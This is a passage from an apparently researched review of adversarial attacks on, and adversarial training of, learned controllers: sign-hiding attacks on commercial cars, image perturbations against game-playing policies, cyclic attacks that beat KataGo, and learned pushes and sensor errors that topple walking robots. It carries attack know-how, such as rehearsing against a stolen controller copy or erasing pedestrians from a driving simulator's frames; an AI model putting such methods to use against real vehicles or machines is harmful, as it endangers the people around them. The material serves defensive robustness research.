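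Combining three attack methods, two public detectors and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 tests, each run three times. The attack failed every time in 28 tests and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But one of the two successful attacks had worked less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so a method's laboratory results were a poor guide to both success and failure on the cars.

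Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. A car that remembers signs this way needs to recognise a sign only once as it approaches, so an attacker has to hide the sign whenever the car might recognise it.

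If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, then

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, hiding a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time, because it must work at all five, while creating a false sign succeeds 96.9% of the time, because it needs to work only once. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for the car's memory of signs it has detected, some that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. The same memory would make a false sign more dangerous, since one mistaken detection lasts until the car has passed. On the cars themselves, they tested only hiding attacks.

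Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. A simpler reason may be that patterns designed on public detectors often don't work on manufacturers' own detectors.

The conditions also favoured the cars. Wang and colleagues drove in bright afternoon sun at 5 mph, the speed limit on the parking roof they used. At that speed a car took over 20 seconds to cover the last 50 m. At 35 mph it would take about three seconds and have far fewer chances to recognise the sign. Three failures in a row also don't rule out an attack that works half the time. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an older counter-example, reports printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, also without access to its software.

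We can't tell from these tests whether adversarial training protected any of the cars, because the manufacturers don't publish how they train their networks. The two formulas suggest what effect it could have. If a hiding attack has a 90% chance of success at each of ten moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach 35% of the time. If training cuts the 90% to 70%, a modest gain by laboratory standards, the attack hides the sign for the whole approach less than 3% of the time. But if training also raised the chance of detecting a nonexistent sign from 5% to 10% at each moment, the car would store a false sign in memory on 65% of approaches instead of 40%.

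## Game-playing policies trained against perturbed images and known opponents

Video games and the board game Go are relevant to learned controllers because a game-playing program's policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, also works in a closed loop. Unlike a physical plant, a game can go badly without anything breaking. Games are also easy to repeat, so researchers can train a new attacker against every defence, which would be hard to do with a real robot.

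Most of these programs learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

### Penalising changes of action

An attacker who alters a program's observations does not change the game itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this by giving the policy an altered state ŝ from a set B(s) of permitted alterations, while the game continues from the true state s. In the paper's example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

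Zhang and colleagues tried to defend the program controlling a simulated hopping robot by attacking it during training, but this greatly reduced the robot's reward after training, both with and without an attack. With standard training, the robot earned a reward of about 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. When they attacked half of the training steps, it earned 174 without an attack and 42 with one. When they attacked every step, it earned 6 without an attack and 4 with one. The results were less drastic with a different learning algorithm, where attacking half the steps lowered the reward under attack in three of five tasks and made little difference in the other two.

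*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a reason why adversarial training can fail. Errors build up over a run of play, so an attack of fixed strength tends to be either too destructive or too mild to learn from, and some attacks make the task impossible even for the best policy.

Zhang and colleagues instead added a penalty for changes of action. Their version for video games, SA-DQN, builds on a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of each action a and takes the action a* with the highest estimate. The penalty for a state s is

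max( max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c )

Suppose a* is "left", and under the worst permitted alteration the estimates are 9 for "left" and 9.5 for "right". The penalty is then 0.5, and it keeps falling until "left" leads by the margin c under every permitted alteration. Finding the worst alteration requires either searching with a method such as PGD or calculating bounds, as in the LiDAR experiment. The bounds can also prove that no permitted alteration changes a given action.

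Zhang and colleagues justified penalties of this kind with a theorem. The most reward an attacker can take away is at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, where

α = 2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × (largest reward per step)

and γ is the rate at which future rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward per step, while the total available is only 100 times that reward. If rewards are never negative, the theorem therefore says something useful only when action probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point. It explains why a penalty might help but rarely gives a usable guarantee.

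The penalty also doesn't measure whether the action is good. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, where the right action depends on the state. The best ordinary policy has a value of 100, but an attacker who can swap the states it observes makes it choose wrongly every time, so its value falls to 0. A policy that picks actions at random has a value of 50 with or without the attacker, because it ignores what it observes. The gesture classifiers that probably answered "idle" to every image were robust for the same reason.

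In video games, training with the penalty worked much better than attacking the program during training. The table gives average scores without an attack and under a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most 1 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

| Game | Standard | Attacked on half of training frames | SA-DQN | SA-DQN actions proven unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 → −21.0 | 10.1 → −21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 100% |
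| Freeway | 34.0 → 0.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |

A 50-step attack did no further damage to SA-DQN, and in Pong no attack within the budget could have changed any action. But SA-DQN scored somewhat lower without an attack in Freeway and BankHeist. On a simulated humanoid robot, a related penalty raised the reward from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack and from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest attack.

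Two details make the video-game results a little less impressive. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) confirms that robustly trained policies are much harder to attack, but points out that SA-DQN and a rival method, RADIAL, received one frame at a time instead of the usual four, which makes robust training easier. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which introduced RADIAL, reports that a policy trained with another standard algorithm, A3C, and no robust training withstood small PGD attacks about as well as SA-DQN. The paper interprets this as a sign that the attacks were weak.

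### Tilted, shifted and brightened screens

SA-DQN and RADIAL protect against tiny changes to each pixel. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) examined how policies trained with these methods perform under changes that can be made without knowledge of the policy, and concluded that policies with standard training are more robust to such changes.

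Korkmaz applied six changes to every frame:

- brightness and contrast, which turn each pixel x into αx + β, as in the blind-spot attack on digit classifiers
- blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours
- rotation by a few degrees
- a shift of one or two pixels
- a slight change of perspective
- the blocky artefacts of image compression

The measure of damage was

impact = (normal score − score with the change) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

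A Pong score runs from −21 to 21, so a fall from 21 to 0 counts as a 50% impact. The table gives average impacts over ten runs.

| Change | BankHeist: standard | SA-DQN | RADIAL | Pong: standard | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97.1% | 88.1% | 95.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression | 98.4% | 96.0% | 100% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Perspective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
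| Blur | 98.3% | 0.3% | 98.5% | 100% | 80.5% | 90.1% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shift | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures don't support the conclusion. The robustly trained policies did worse than the standard one in 11 of 24 comparisons, better in 8 and the same in 5, but they were never worse by more than 3.8 points. The largest difference by far was in their favour. In BankHeist, blur ruined the standard policy but left SA-DQN almost unaffected. Korkmaz used the same settings that had already broken the standard policies, and nearly every policy lost nearly all its performance at those settings, so the test can't rank them.

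Korkmaz's second experiment, which varied the size of the changes, provides better evidence. Raising the brightness by a β between 3.1 and 20 made the adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the standard one. Korkmaz reports that the standard policy also did better across a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression. Adversarial training did harm in the strict sense here, because the policy did worse than its standard-trained counterpart.

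### Whether the comparison is fair

SA-DQN's training allowed each pixel to change by up to 1 brightness level. If β is on the same 0 to 255 scale, as its values suggest, the damaging brightness changes were 3 to 20 times larger. A rotation or shift changes some pixels even more, because a pixel at the edge of an object can change from the object's brightness to the background's.

Korkmaz argued that counting brightness levels is the wrong way to measure the size of an image change, and instead used LPIPS, which measures visual difference from the activations inside an image network. By that measure, rotating the BankHeist screen (0.052) was a slightly smaller change than an adversarial attack (0.066), and changing the perspective in Pong was a far smaller one (0.014 against 0.613). But that attack looks for the smallest change that alters the action, and it was not limited to the perturbation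 budget used in training.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that allow a fairer comparison. In Freeway, a PGD attack with a budget of 1 had an LPIPS of 0.0018. Rotating the screen by one degree had an LPIPS of 0.035 and shifting it slightly had one of 0.074, roughly 20 and 40 times as much. The natural changes were therefore much larger than anything in the training, whichever measure is used, but smaller than a PGD attack with a budget of 15, which had an LPIPS of 0.167.

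SA-DQN's guarantees therefore still hold, since they never covered a tilted screen. The difference in size explains why the protection stopped, but not why a policy with standard training coped better with a modest change in brightness. Something about SA-DQN's training must have made its policy more sensitive.

Korkmaz's explanation uses spatial frequency. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, where low frequencies describe gradual changes across the whole frame and high frequencies describe fine detail. With F(u, v) as the strength of the wave that repeats u times in one direction and v times in the other, the energy at frequency f is

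E(f) = sum of |F(u, v)|² over all u, v with max(u, v) = f

Adversarial attacks added energy at high frequencies, while compression removed it, and changes in brightness, contrast and perspective mostly affected low frequencies. Korkmaz argues that training that focuses on resisting high-frequency noise leaves a policy more vulnerable at other frequencies.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) offers some independent support for this explanation. It found that the smallest changes that fool adversarially trained policies lie at lower frequencies than those that fool standard ones. The blur result also fits, because a policy that has learned to ignore fine pixel noise should lose little when blur removes fine detail. But compression also removes fine detail, and it ruined SA-DQN in both games. The frequency analysis describes the altered images, not the policies.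 Testing the explanation would require training a policy against low-frequency changes and checking whether the sensitivity to brightness disappears.

Korkmaz's other studies give mixed evidence on whether the training moves a policy's weaknesses or leaves them in place. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed the directions in which a small change to the image most affects a policy's choice of action. Robust training produced different directions from standard training, and the sensitivity fluctuated much more over time, which suggests that the training had moved the weakness instead of removing it. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) reported that the two kinds of policy share weaknesses. A perturbation computed on a standard policy for the game CrazyClimber lowered the performance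 of adversarially trained policies by 54.6% in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong. If the Pong policy had the guarantees that Zhang and colleagues proved for theirs, that perturbation must also have exceeded the size limit used in training.

This is decent evidence that robust training can make a policy more sensitive to lighting, but much weaker evidence that standard training is more robust in general. Sensitivity to lighting alone would be a serious problem for a machine with a camera. Adversarially trained driving networks failed in a similar way on autumn roads, and nobody has established the cause of either result.

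### Later defences and a stronger attack

Newer methods handle larger pixel changes. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports that one of them, CAR-DQN, was trained with a budget of 1 and performed well under attacks with budgets of 3 and 5. It also scores well without an attack. These attacks still make only small changes spread over the pixels, so the results don't address Korkmaz's objection.

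A defence called DP-DQN comes closer. It combines a cautious policy with a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones and estimates the true screen from what the program has received. When Sun and colleagues applied two of Korkmaz's changes in Freeway, DP-DQN scored 27.2 with the screen rotated by one degree and 26.8 with it shifted. A standard policy scores 34.1 on a normal screen, so the loss was about a fifth, compared with a nearly total loss in Korkmaz's tests. The games and angles differ, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The reconstruction, which is not adversarial training, probably accounts for most of it.

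Sun and colleagues then built an attack that changes what the image shows. It uses its own diffusion model to generate a realistic next frame from the preceding ones, steering the result towards a frame that will make the policy act badly. In the driving simulator AirSim, the attack can erase the pedestrians from a crosswalk. The attacker knows the policy and its defences, and can see the true state throughout. The table gives average scores when the attack alters every frame. WocaR-DQN is another method that trains for worst-case reward, and DMBP is another reconstruction defence.

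| Policy | Freeway | AirSim |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no attack | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| Standard | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 5.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 5.2 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 0.9 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 18.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 20.8 |

In Freeway, robust training helped a great deal against an attack far outside its budget, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Korkmaz's conclusion. It did not help in the driving simulator, the only environment here that resembles a car. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN all scored below the standard policy there, and none of them beat it in the three other versions of the attack that Sun and colleagues tried. However, scores varied a lot between runs, and the comparison gives an unattacked score only for the standard policy, so the robust policies may have driven worse even without an attack.

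Training may be unable to solve this problem. If an altered image is one that could really occur, a policy that depends on that image alone has no information to distinguish it from a real one. Sun and colleagues note that the version of their attack that invents an entire false history can be detected once the program has access to one true state. This suggests that a vehicle would benefit more from a second sensor than from more training.

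Other researchers have let the attacker learn too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposed training a policy and an attacker alternately. According to Sun and colleagues, such methods need a lot of computation and don't scale to image inputs. They are also hard to evaluate. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learned attackers are sensitive to their settings, and therefore tests each policy against a large and varied set of these attackers.

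### Go programs that learned to beat one attacker

In Go, an attacker can only make legal moves, so researchers don't have to decide which image changes count as attacks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies Go as a favourable case for robustness, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and the game already requires playing well against an attacker.

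Tseng and colleagues worked with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by playing against itself. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker led KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them, and KataGo failed to detect that its ring was about to be captured. Tseng and colleagues call this a cyclic attack.

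Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added the first in December 2022, by starting some practice games from hand-written positions with such rings. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it, for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks process a board one small area at a time.

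Both kinds of adversarial training worked against the attackers used in training. The defender trained on hand-written positions did well against the original attacker, and the nine-round defender quickly learned to beat each attacker in over 95% of games at a moderate search setting. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers, which could query the defender's network but not see its weights. Search depth in the table is the number of positions the defender examines before each move, and 64 is enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

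| Defender | New attacker's method | Search depth | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, continued from round nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
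| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones in a line of play that depended on capturing one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position blocked the recapture. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the newer cyclic one to the training. Tseng and colleagues still found another cyclic attack that beat the May version.

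Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with different sizes, locations or stones inside. Humans find these differences subtle and defend against all of them about equally well, but the defenders did not generalise in this way. They seem to have learned to recognise particular rings rather than how to judge whether any ring is in danger. Amateurs easily learn to make that judgement, but KataGo did not, despite training on many examples where the game depended on it.

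The transformer's failure shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only meets an opponent with the same weaknesses. They think adversarial training might still work with a large and varied enough collection of attacks, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. But such a collection is hard to produce, since finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them.

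Adversarial training also did not make KataGo easier to beat overall. The original attacker won 97% of games against the undefended program at a search depth of 4,096, while the separately trained attacker stopped improving at 4% against the nine-round defender at the same depth. An attacker with more training did better, but the defence had made winning take more training. The defence helped less at shallow depths. At a depth of 256, the separately trained attacker was winning over 60% of games after about 500 days of computation on a single graphics processor, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. A controller that has to act within a fraction of a second would also be limited to a shallow search.

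These attackers needed a great many practice games. An intruder in a plant couldn't rehearse on the running equipment without someone noticing, but could practise against a stolen copy of the controller in a good simulator. Training the new attackers also took much less computation than training the defences. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the nine-round defender's training computation, and the attacker that won 42% of games against the deepest search used 26%.

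## Robot controllers trained against a learned opponent

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error falls thousands of times, so researchers usually train its controller in simulation and then copy it to the real machine. No simulator matches real conditions exactly. The real robot may be heavier, its motors slower or the floor more slippery, and a robot that walked well in simulation may then fall over.

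*Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes domain randomisation as the dominant way to bridge this gap. Developers randomly vary the simulator's settings during training, hoping that the real world lies within the range the controller has practised on. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies masses, friction and contact forces. Another approach is to train the controller against a second network that learns which disturbances do the most harm, much as the Go programs were trained against learned attackers.

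### A second network that pushes the robot

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, started from the idea that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. Suppose the simulated robot has mass m and the real one has mass m + Δ. A motor force F then gives the real robot an acceleration a, where (m + Δ)a = F. This rearranges to

m · a = F − Δ · a

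The heavier robot therefore moves as the simulated one would if a force of Δ · a pushed against it. With 2 kg of extra mass and an acceleration of 3 m/s², that force is 6 N. Higher friction similarly acts like a force at the points of contact, opposing the motion. A controller that can withstand any push up to a certain size should also cope with many simulator errors, including ones nobody thought to randomise.

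Trying every possible push would take too long, so Pinto and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to find harmful ones. At each step, both networks observe the state s. The controller μ chooses a motor command a¹, the adversary ν chooses a force a², and the simulator computes the next state and a reward r. The controller receives r and the adversary receives −r, which makes this a zero-sum game. The objective is:

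maximise over μ: [ min over ν of the expected total of r(s, a¹, a²) ]

This is the min-max form of adversarial training, with a reward in place of the loss and a limit on the adversary's force in place of the perturbation budget. The method is ordinary reinforcement learning when the limit is zero. If the limit is very high, the adversary can always make the task impossible, and the controller learns nothing useful.

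The two networks train in alternation. The controller learns for a number of updates while the adversary stays fixed, and then they switch. Pinto and colleagues warned that a controller could overfit to an adversary that never changed.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and moving a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a two-legged walker and a swimming robot forward. The adversary pushed on places the researchers had chosen, such as the feet and torso. With no disturbance, adversarial training raised the best controller's reward from 5,093 to 5,444 on the cheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 on the walker. It lowered the reward by about 1% on the hopper and the swimming robot, and made no difference on the pole. Unlike most of the image classifiers, these controllers lost almost no performance in ordinary conditions.

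Pinto and colleagues then changed the robots' mass and friction, which had been constant during training. Changes in friction sharply reduced the reward of the standard controllers, while the adversarially trained ones lost less. When both changed, adversarial training gave the hopper and cheetah a higher reward for most combinations of mass and friction. The paper shows these gains in graphs but gives no overall number. The adversarially trained controllers also did better against new adversaries trained after the controllers were finished, although the new adversaries pushed on the same parts of the body as the original ones.

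### A wind that always comes from one side

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives an example of how a controller can overfit to its opponent. A robot is learning to walk east while the adversary provides a wind from the north or south. Suppose the wind always blows from the north with a force of 10 N. The robot learns to push north with 10 N to walk straight. If the wind stops, the robot still pushes north with 10 N. If the wind starts blowing from the south, the two forces add up to 20 N. In both cases the robot does worse than one with standard training, which would face no sideways force without wind and only 10 N with wind from the south.

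Continuing to train the adversary may not help. Once the robot leans north, the adversary does best by switching to a south wind. The robot then learns to lean south, and this cycle can repeat without the robot ever learning to be ready for both winds. To teach the robot to be ready for both, the adversary would have to choose a direction at random before each run and keep to it. Standard networks can add random noise to the force at each step, but this noise averages out over a run, so the robot learns to expect a wind that cancels itself out.

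Vinitsky and colleagues trained several adversaries with different random starting weights and picked one at random for each run. If the robot leans too far to resist one adversary's push, another can exploit this by pushing the other way.

The experiments used the hopper, the cheetah and a four-legged "ant", with ten training runs for each version. An adversary could change each motor command by up to a quarter of the robot's own maximum. The first test scaled the robot's mass and friction, by factors of 0.7 to 1.3 for the hopper and over wider ranges for the others. The held-out test gave different parts of the body different friction. The table gives average rewards.

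| Robot and test | Standard | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Cheetah, first | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, first | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
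| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

In the first test, training against a single adversary slightly lowered the reward for two robots and barely changed it for the third. Vinitsky and colleagues concluded that a single adversary gives no consistent benefit. But they had also used this test to choose their training settings, so the held-out test is better evidence. In the held-out test, training against a single adversary helped all three robots and nearly doubled the hopper's reward. Training against populations of adversaries worked even better in almost every case, although the gain was large only for the hopper.

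The better evidence of overfitting comes from testing controllers against adversaries from other training runs. Controllers trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against the others, while those trained against three coped with all of them. The test was fairly easy because none of the unfamiliar adversaries had trained against the controller they faced. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries in a population might simply be weaker, but controllers trained against a population earned better rewards after changes in mass and friction, which makes this less likely.

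Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues got better results from a single adversary because Pinto's group chose by hand where it could push. Vinitsky and colleagues also point out that changes to motor commands can't imitate every change in mass or friction, which may be another reason for the difference.

Domain randomisation did best on the hopper and ant, helped by training on the same range of settings as the first test. On the cheetah, it reduced the reward by about a third, even in that test. Randomisation maximises average reward across the settings, and the controller learned to do well at low friction at the expense of the others. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomisation produced the most robust controller. A poorly chosen range can therefore do more harm than a single adversary did in these experiments.

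Adding adversaries helps only up to a point. The hopper's held-out reward peaked with three adversaries and then tended to decline as the number rose to eleven, perhaps because each adversary got less training. A population of adversaries may also include unlikely scenarios that make a controller too cautious. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, 2023) proposes training on average performance against the k worst adversaries instead of performance against only the worst one.

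### Attacks on motor commands

An intruder between a controller and its motors could alter commands the way Vinitsky and colleagues' adversaries did. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained attackers to do this to simulated robots driving towards a goal, with each attacker trying to steer the robot to a different place. The attackers did better when they received only the robot's commands and the distance to their own goal than when they also received its sensor readings.

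Lee and colleagues tried three kinds of adversarial training, and only fine-tuning a trained controller against a trained attacker worked. Training a new controller didn't work, either with a new attacker trained alongside it or against an already trained one. The table gives the average number of goals reached in a 1,000-step run when the two goals were at least 0.5 distance units apart.

| Goals reached | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
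|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal, under attack | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Robot's own goal, under attack | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Robot's own goal, no attack | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Fine-tuning cut the attacker's success by almost half, but the robot reached 18% fewer goals when there was no attack. With fine-tuning, the robot reaches more of its own goals overall if attacks occur in more than about 30% of runs. The case for fine-tuning is stronger if being steered to the attacker's goal does serious damage.

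The benefit also depended heavily on the random seed, and some controllers remained vulnerable. Lee and colleagues suggest that these controllers may have had no successful runs to learn from because the attacks were so strong. The attacker stayed fixed during fine-tuning, which makes resisting it a lenient test, because Lee and colleagues expected an old attacker to do poorly against a substantially retrained controller unless the attacker was retrained too.

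Controllers that often used the most extreme commands available were naturally harder to attack, and Lee and colleagues hoped that adversarial training would encourage this behaviour. Part of the advantage could come from how a simulator handles limits. If it cuts the sum of command and disturbance back to the permitted range, a disturbance can't add power to a motor already at full power. Vinitsky and colleagues limited the command and the disturbance separately to prevent this. On a real machine, this kind of robustness would wear out the parts, because constantly switching between extremes causes friction and fatigue.

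Similar switching appeared in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2020). One network balanced a pole on a simulated cart while another varied the friction and moved the target the cart had to follow. The trained controller met the safety requirements in all 1,000 test runs against its opponent, and a conventional controller failed in a few. But the trained controller's force switched rapidly back and forth. The researchers also had to adjust by hand how much each network trained so that the opponent was challenging but beatable, and they note that the method gives no worst-case guarantee.

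### A four-legged robot under attack

The most favourable evidence for this kind of training comes from ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first attacked a simple walking controller in simulation. Their learned attacker could push the body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot. Four standard tests with random pushes within the same limits caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made the robot fall every time.

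People also found this weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, which controlled pushes and some of the robot's movement commands. Only three succeeded. The robot stayed up for an average of 4 to 11.5 seconds against them, compared with 1.4 seconds against a learned attacker with similarly limited information and speed.

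Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger controller, which a team had used in an underground robotics competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its developers had trained it in simulations with randomised settings and disturbances. The attacker could do three things:

- change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s and the commanded turning rate by up to 0.5 rad/s
- add errors of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its own orientation
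- push its feet with up to 15 N

Each kind of disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so the attack had to be smooth. The 3° limit was realistic, because a motion-capture system had recorded errors of nearly 3° on a flat indoor floor. Any two kinds of disturbance together toppled the robot, but no single kind did.

The attacker's objective mattered too. When Shi and colleagues used a zero-sum reward, the attacker made the robot walk badly but didn't make it fall. They therefore rewarded the attacker for causing falls and signs of instability, such as tilting and shaking.

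Tests on the real robot used only false commands and orientation errors, because the simulated pushes could not be reproduced precisely. Both in simulation and on the real robot, orientation errors of up to 3° made the robot lose its balance, but it stayed up with errors of up to 2°.

To fix the weakness, Shi and colleagues continued the controller's training in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the learned attacker instead of random disturbances. A new attacker trained against the fine-tuned controller failed both in simulation and on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5° and an operator adding pushes. The fine-tuned controller also kept the robot balanced on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the robot quickly lost its balance under the original controller. Ordinary walking hardly changed, with the average error in following speed commands changing by at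 most 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

Shi and colleagues ran the hardware attacks on flat ground and stopped them before the robot fell, to protect it. The results show that the weakness and the improvement carried over to the real robot, but they don't give a success rate, because the number of trials isn't reported. Shi and colleagues also didn't attack the robot's 208 measurements of terrain height, which may be vulnerable too.

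If one new attacker fails to defeat a controller, that is also weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because each training run tends to settle on a single type of attack. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this by training the simple controller with random pushes mainly from the front and back. The first attacker toppled it to the left. Fine-tuning fixed that, but a second attacker then toppled it to the right. The controller became more resistant on both sides only after another round of fine-tuning. The wind example showed the same pattern. In Go, new attackers were still winning after nine rounds of training.

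In simulation, learned attacks toppled a robot whose controller had been trained with random pushes of up to 100 N, even though the attacks stayed within that limit. The controller withstood stronger attacks than one trained without random pushes, and a version fine-tuned on learned attacks withstood even stronger ones. Shi and colleagues also toppled a robot with a conventional controller, which plans movements using a model of the robot, so the vulnerability isn't limited to neural networks.

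### A humanoid on slopes and stairs

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared as *Keep on Going*, reports hardware success rates, which the ANYmal tests lacked. The attacker can alter the robot's sensor readings, commands and motor strength, but incurs a penalty of λ for every step on which it attacks. It therefore learns to save its attacks for moments when the robot is vulnerable, such as the transition from flat ground to stairs. Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker and the controller alternately, starting with a controller that could already walk.

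In simulation, a controller trained with domain randomisation succeeded 94.4% of the time under random disturbances but never under the learned attack. The adversarially trained controller succeeded 97.4% of the time under random disturbances and 95.7% under the learned attack. The random and learned disturbances affected the same quantities and had the same limits, so larger disturbances can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a test in which a new attacker trained against the finished controller.

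They then ran both controllers on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with 20 attempts on each kind of terrain.

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Across all 100 attempts, the success rate rose from 64% to 90%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Another pair of controllers had to follow a 48-second dance. The one trained with domain randomisation lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished. Some of the improvement may have come from longer training, since adversarial training began with an already trained controller. No one attacked the real robot, so these results show better performance on difficult ground but don't show whether the controller can resist an intruder.

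### Conditions behind success and failure

Realistic disturbances probably helped. Shi and colleagues based their limits on errors measured on real robots, and Zhang and colleagues altered quantities that engineers already randomise. Vinitsky and colleagues instead changed motor commands, and those changes could imitate only some of the differences in their tests. But realism alone can't explain the results, because populations of adversaries did better than single adversaries that used the same kind of disturbance.

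Updating the attacker throughout training was not enough to make controllers robust. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, controllers trained against a single adversary did badly against other adversaries, even though the training adversary kept learning. Lee and colleagues' first method, which updated both the controller and the attacker, also failed. New attackers may need to differ from the old ones, as they do in a population or when a new attacker can push from another side.

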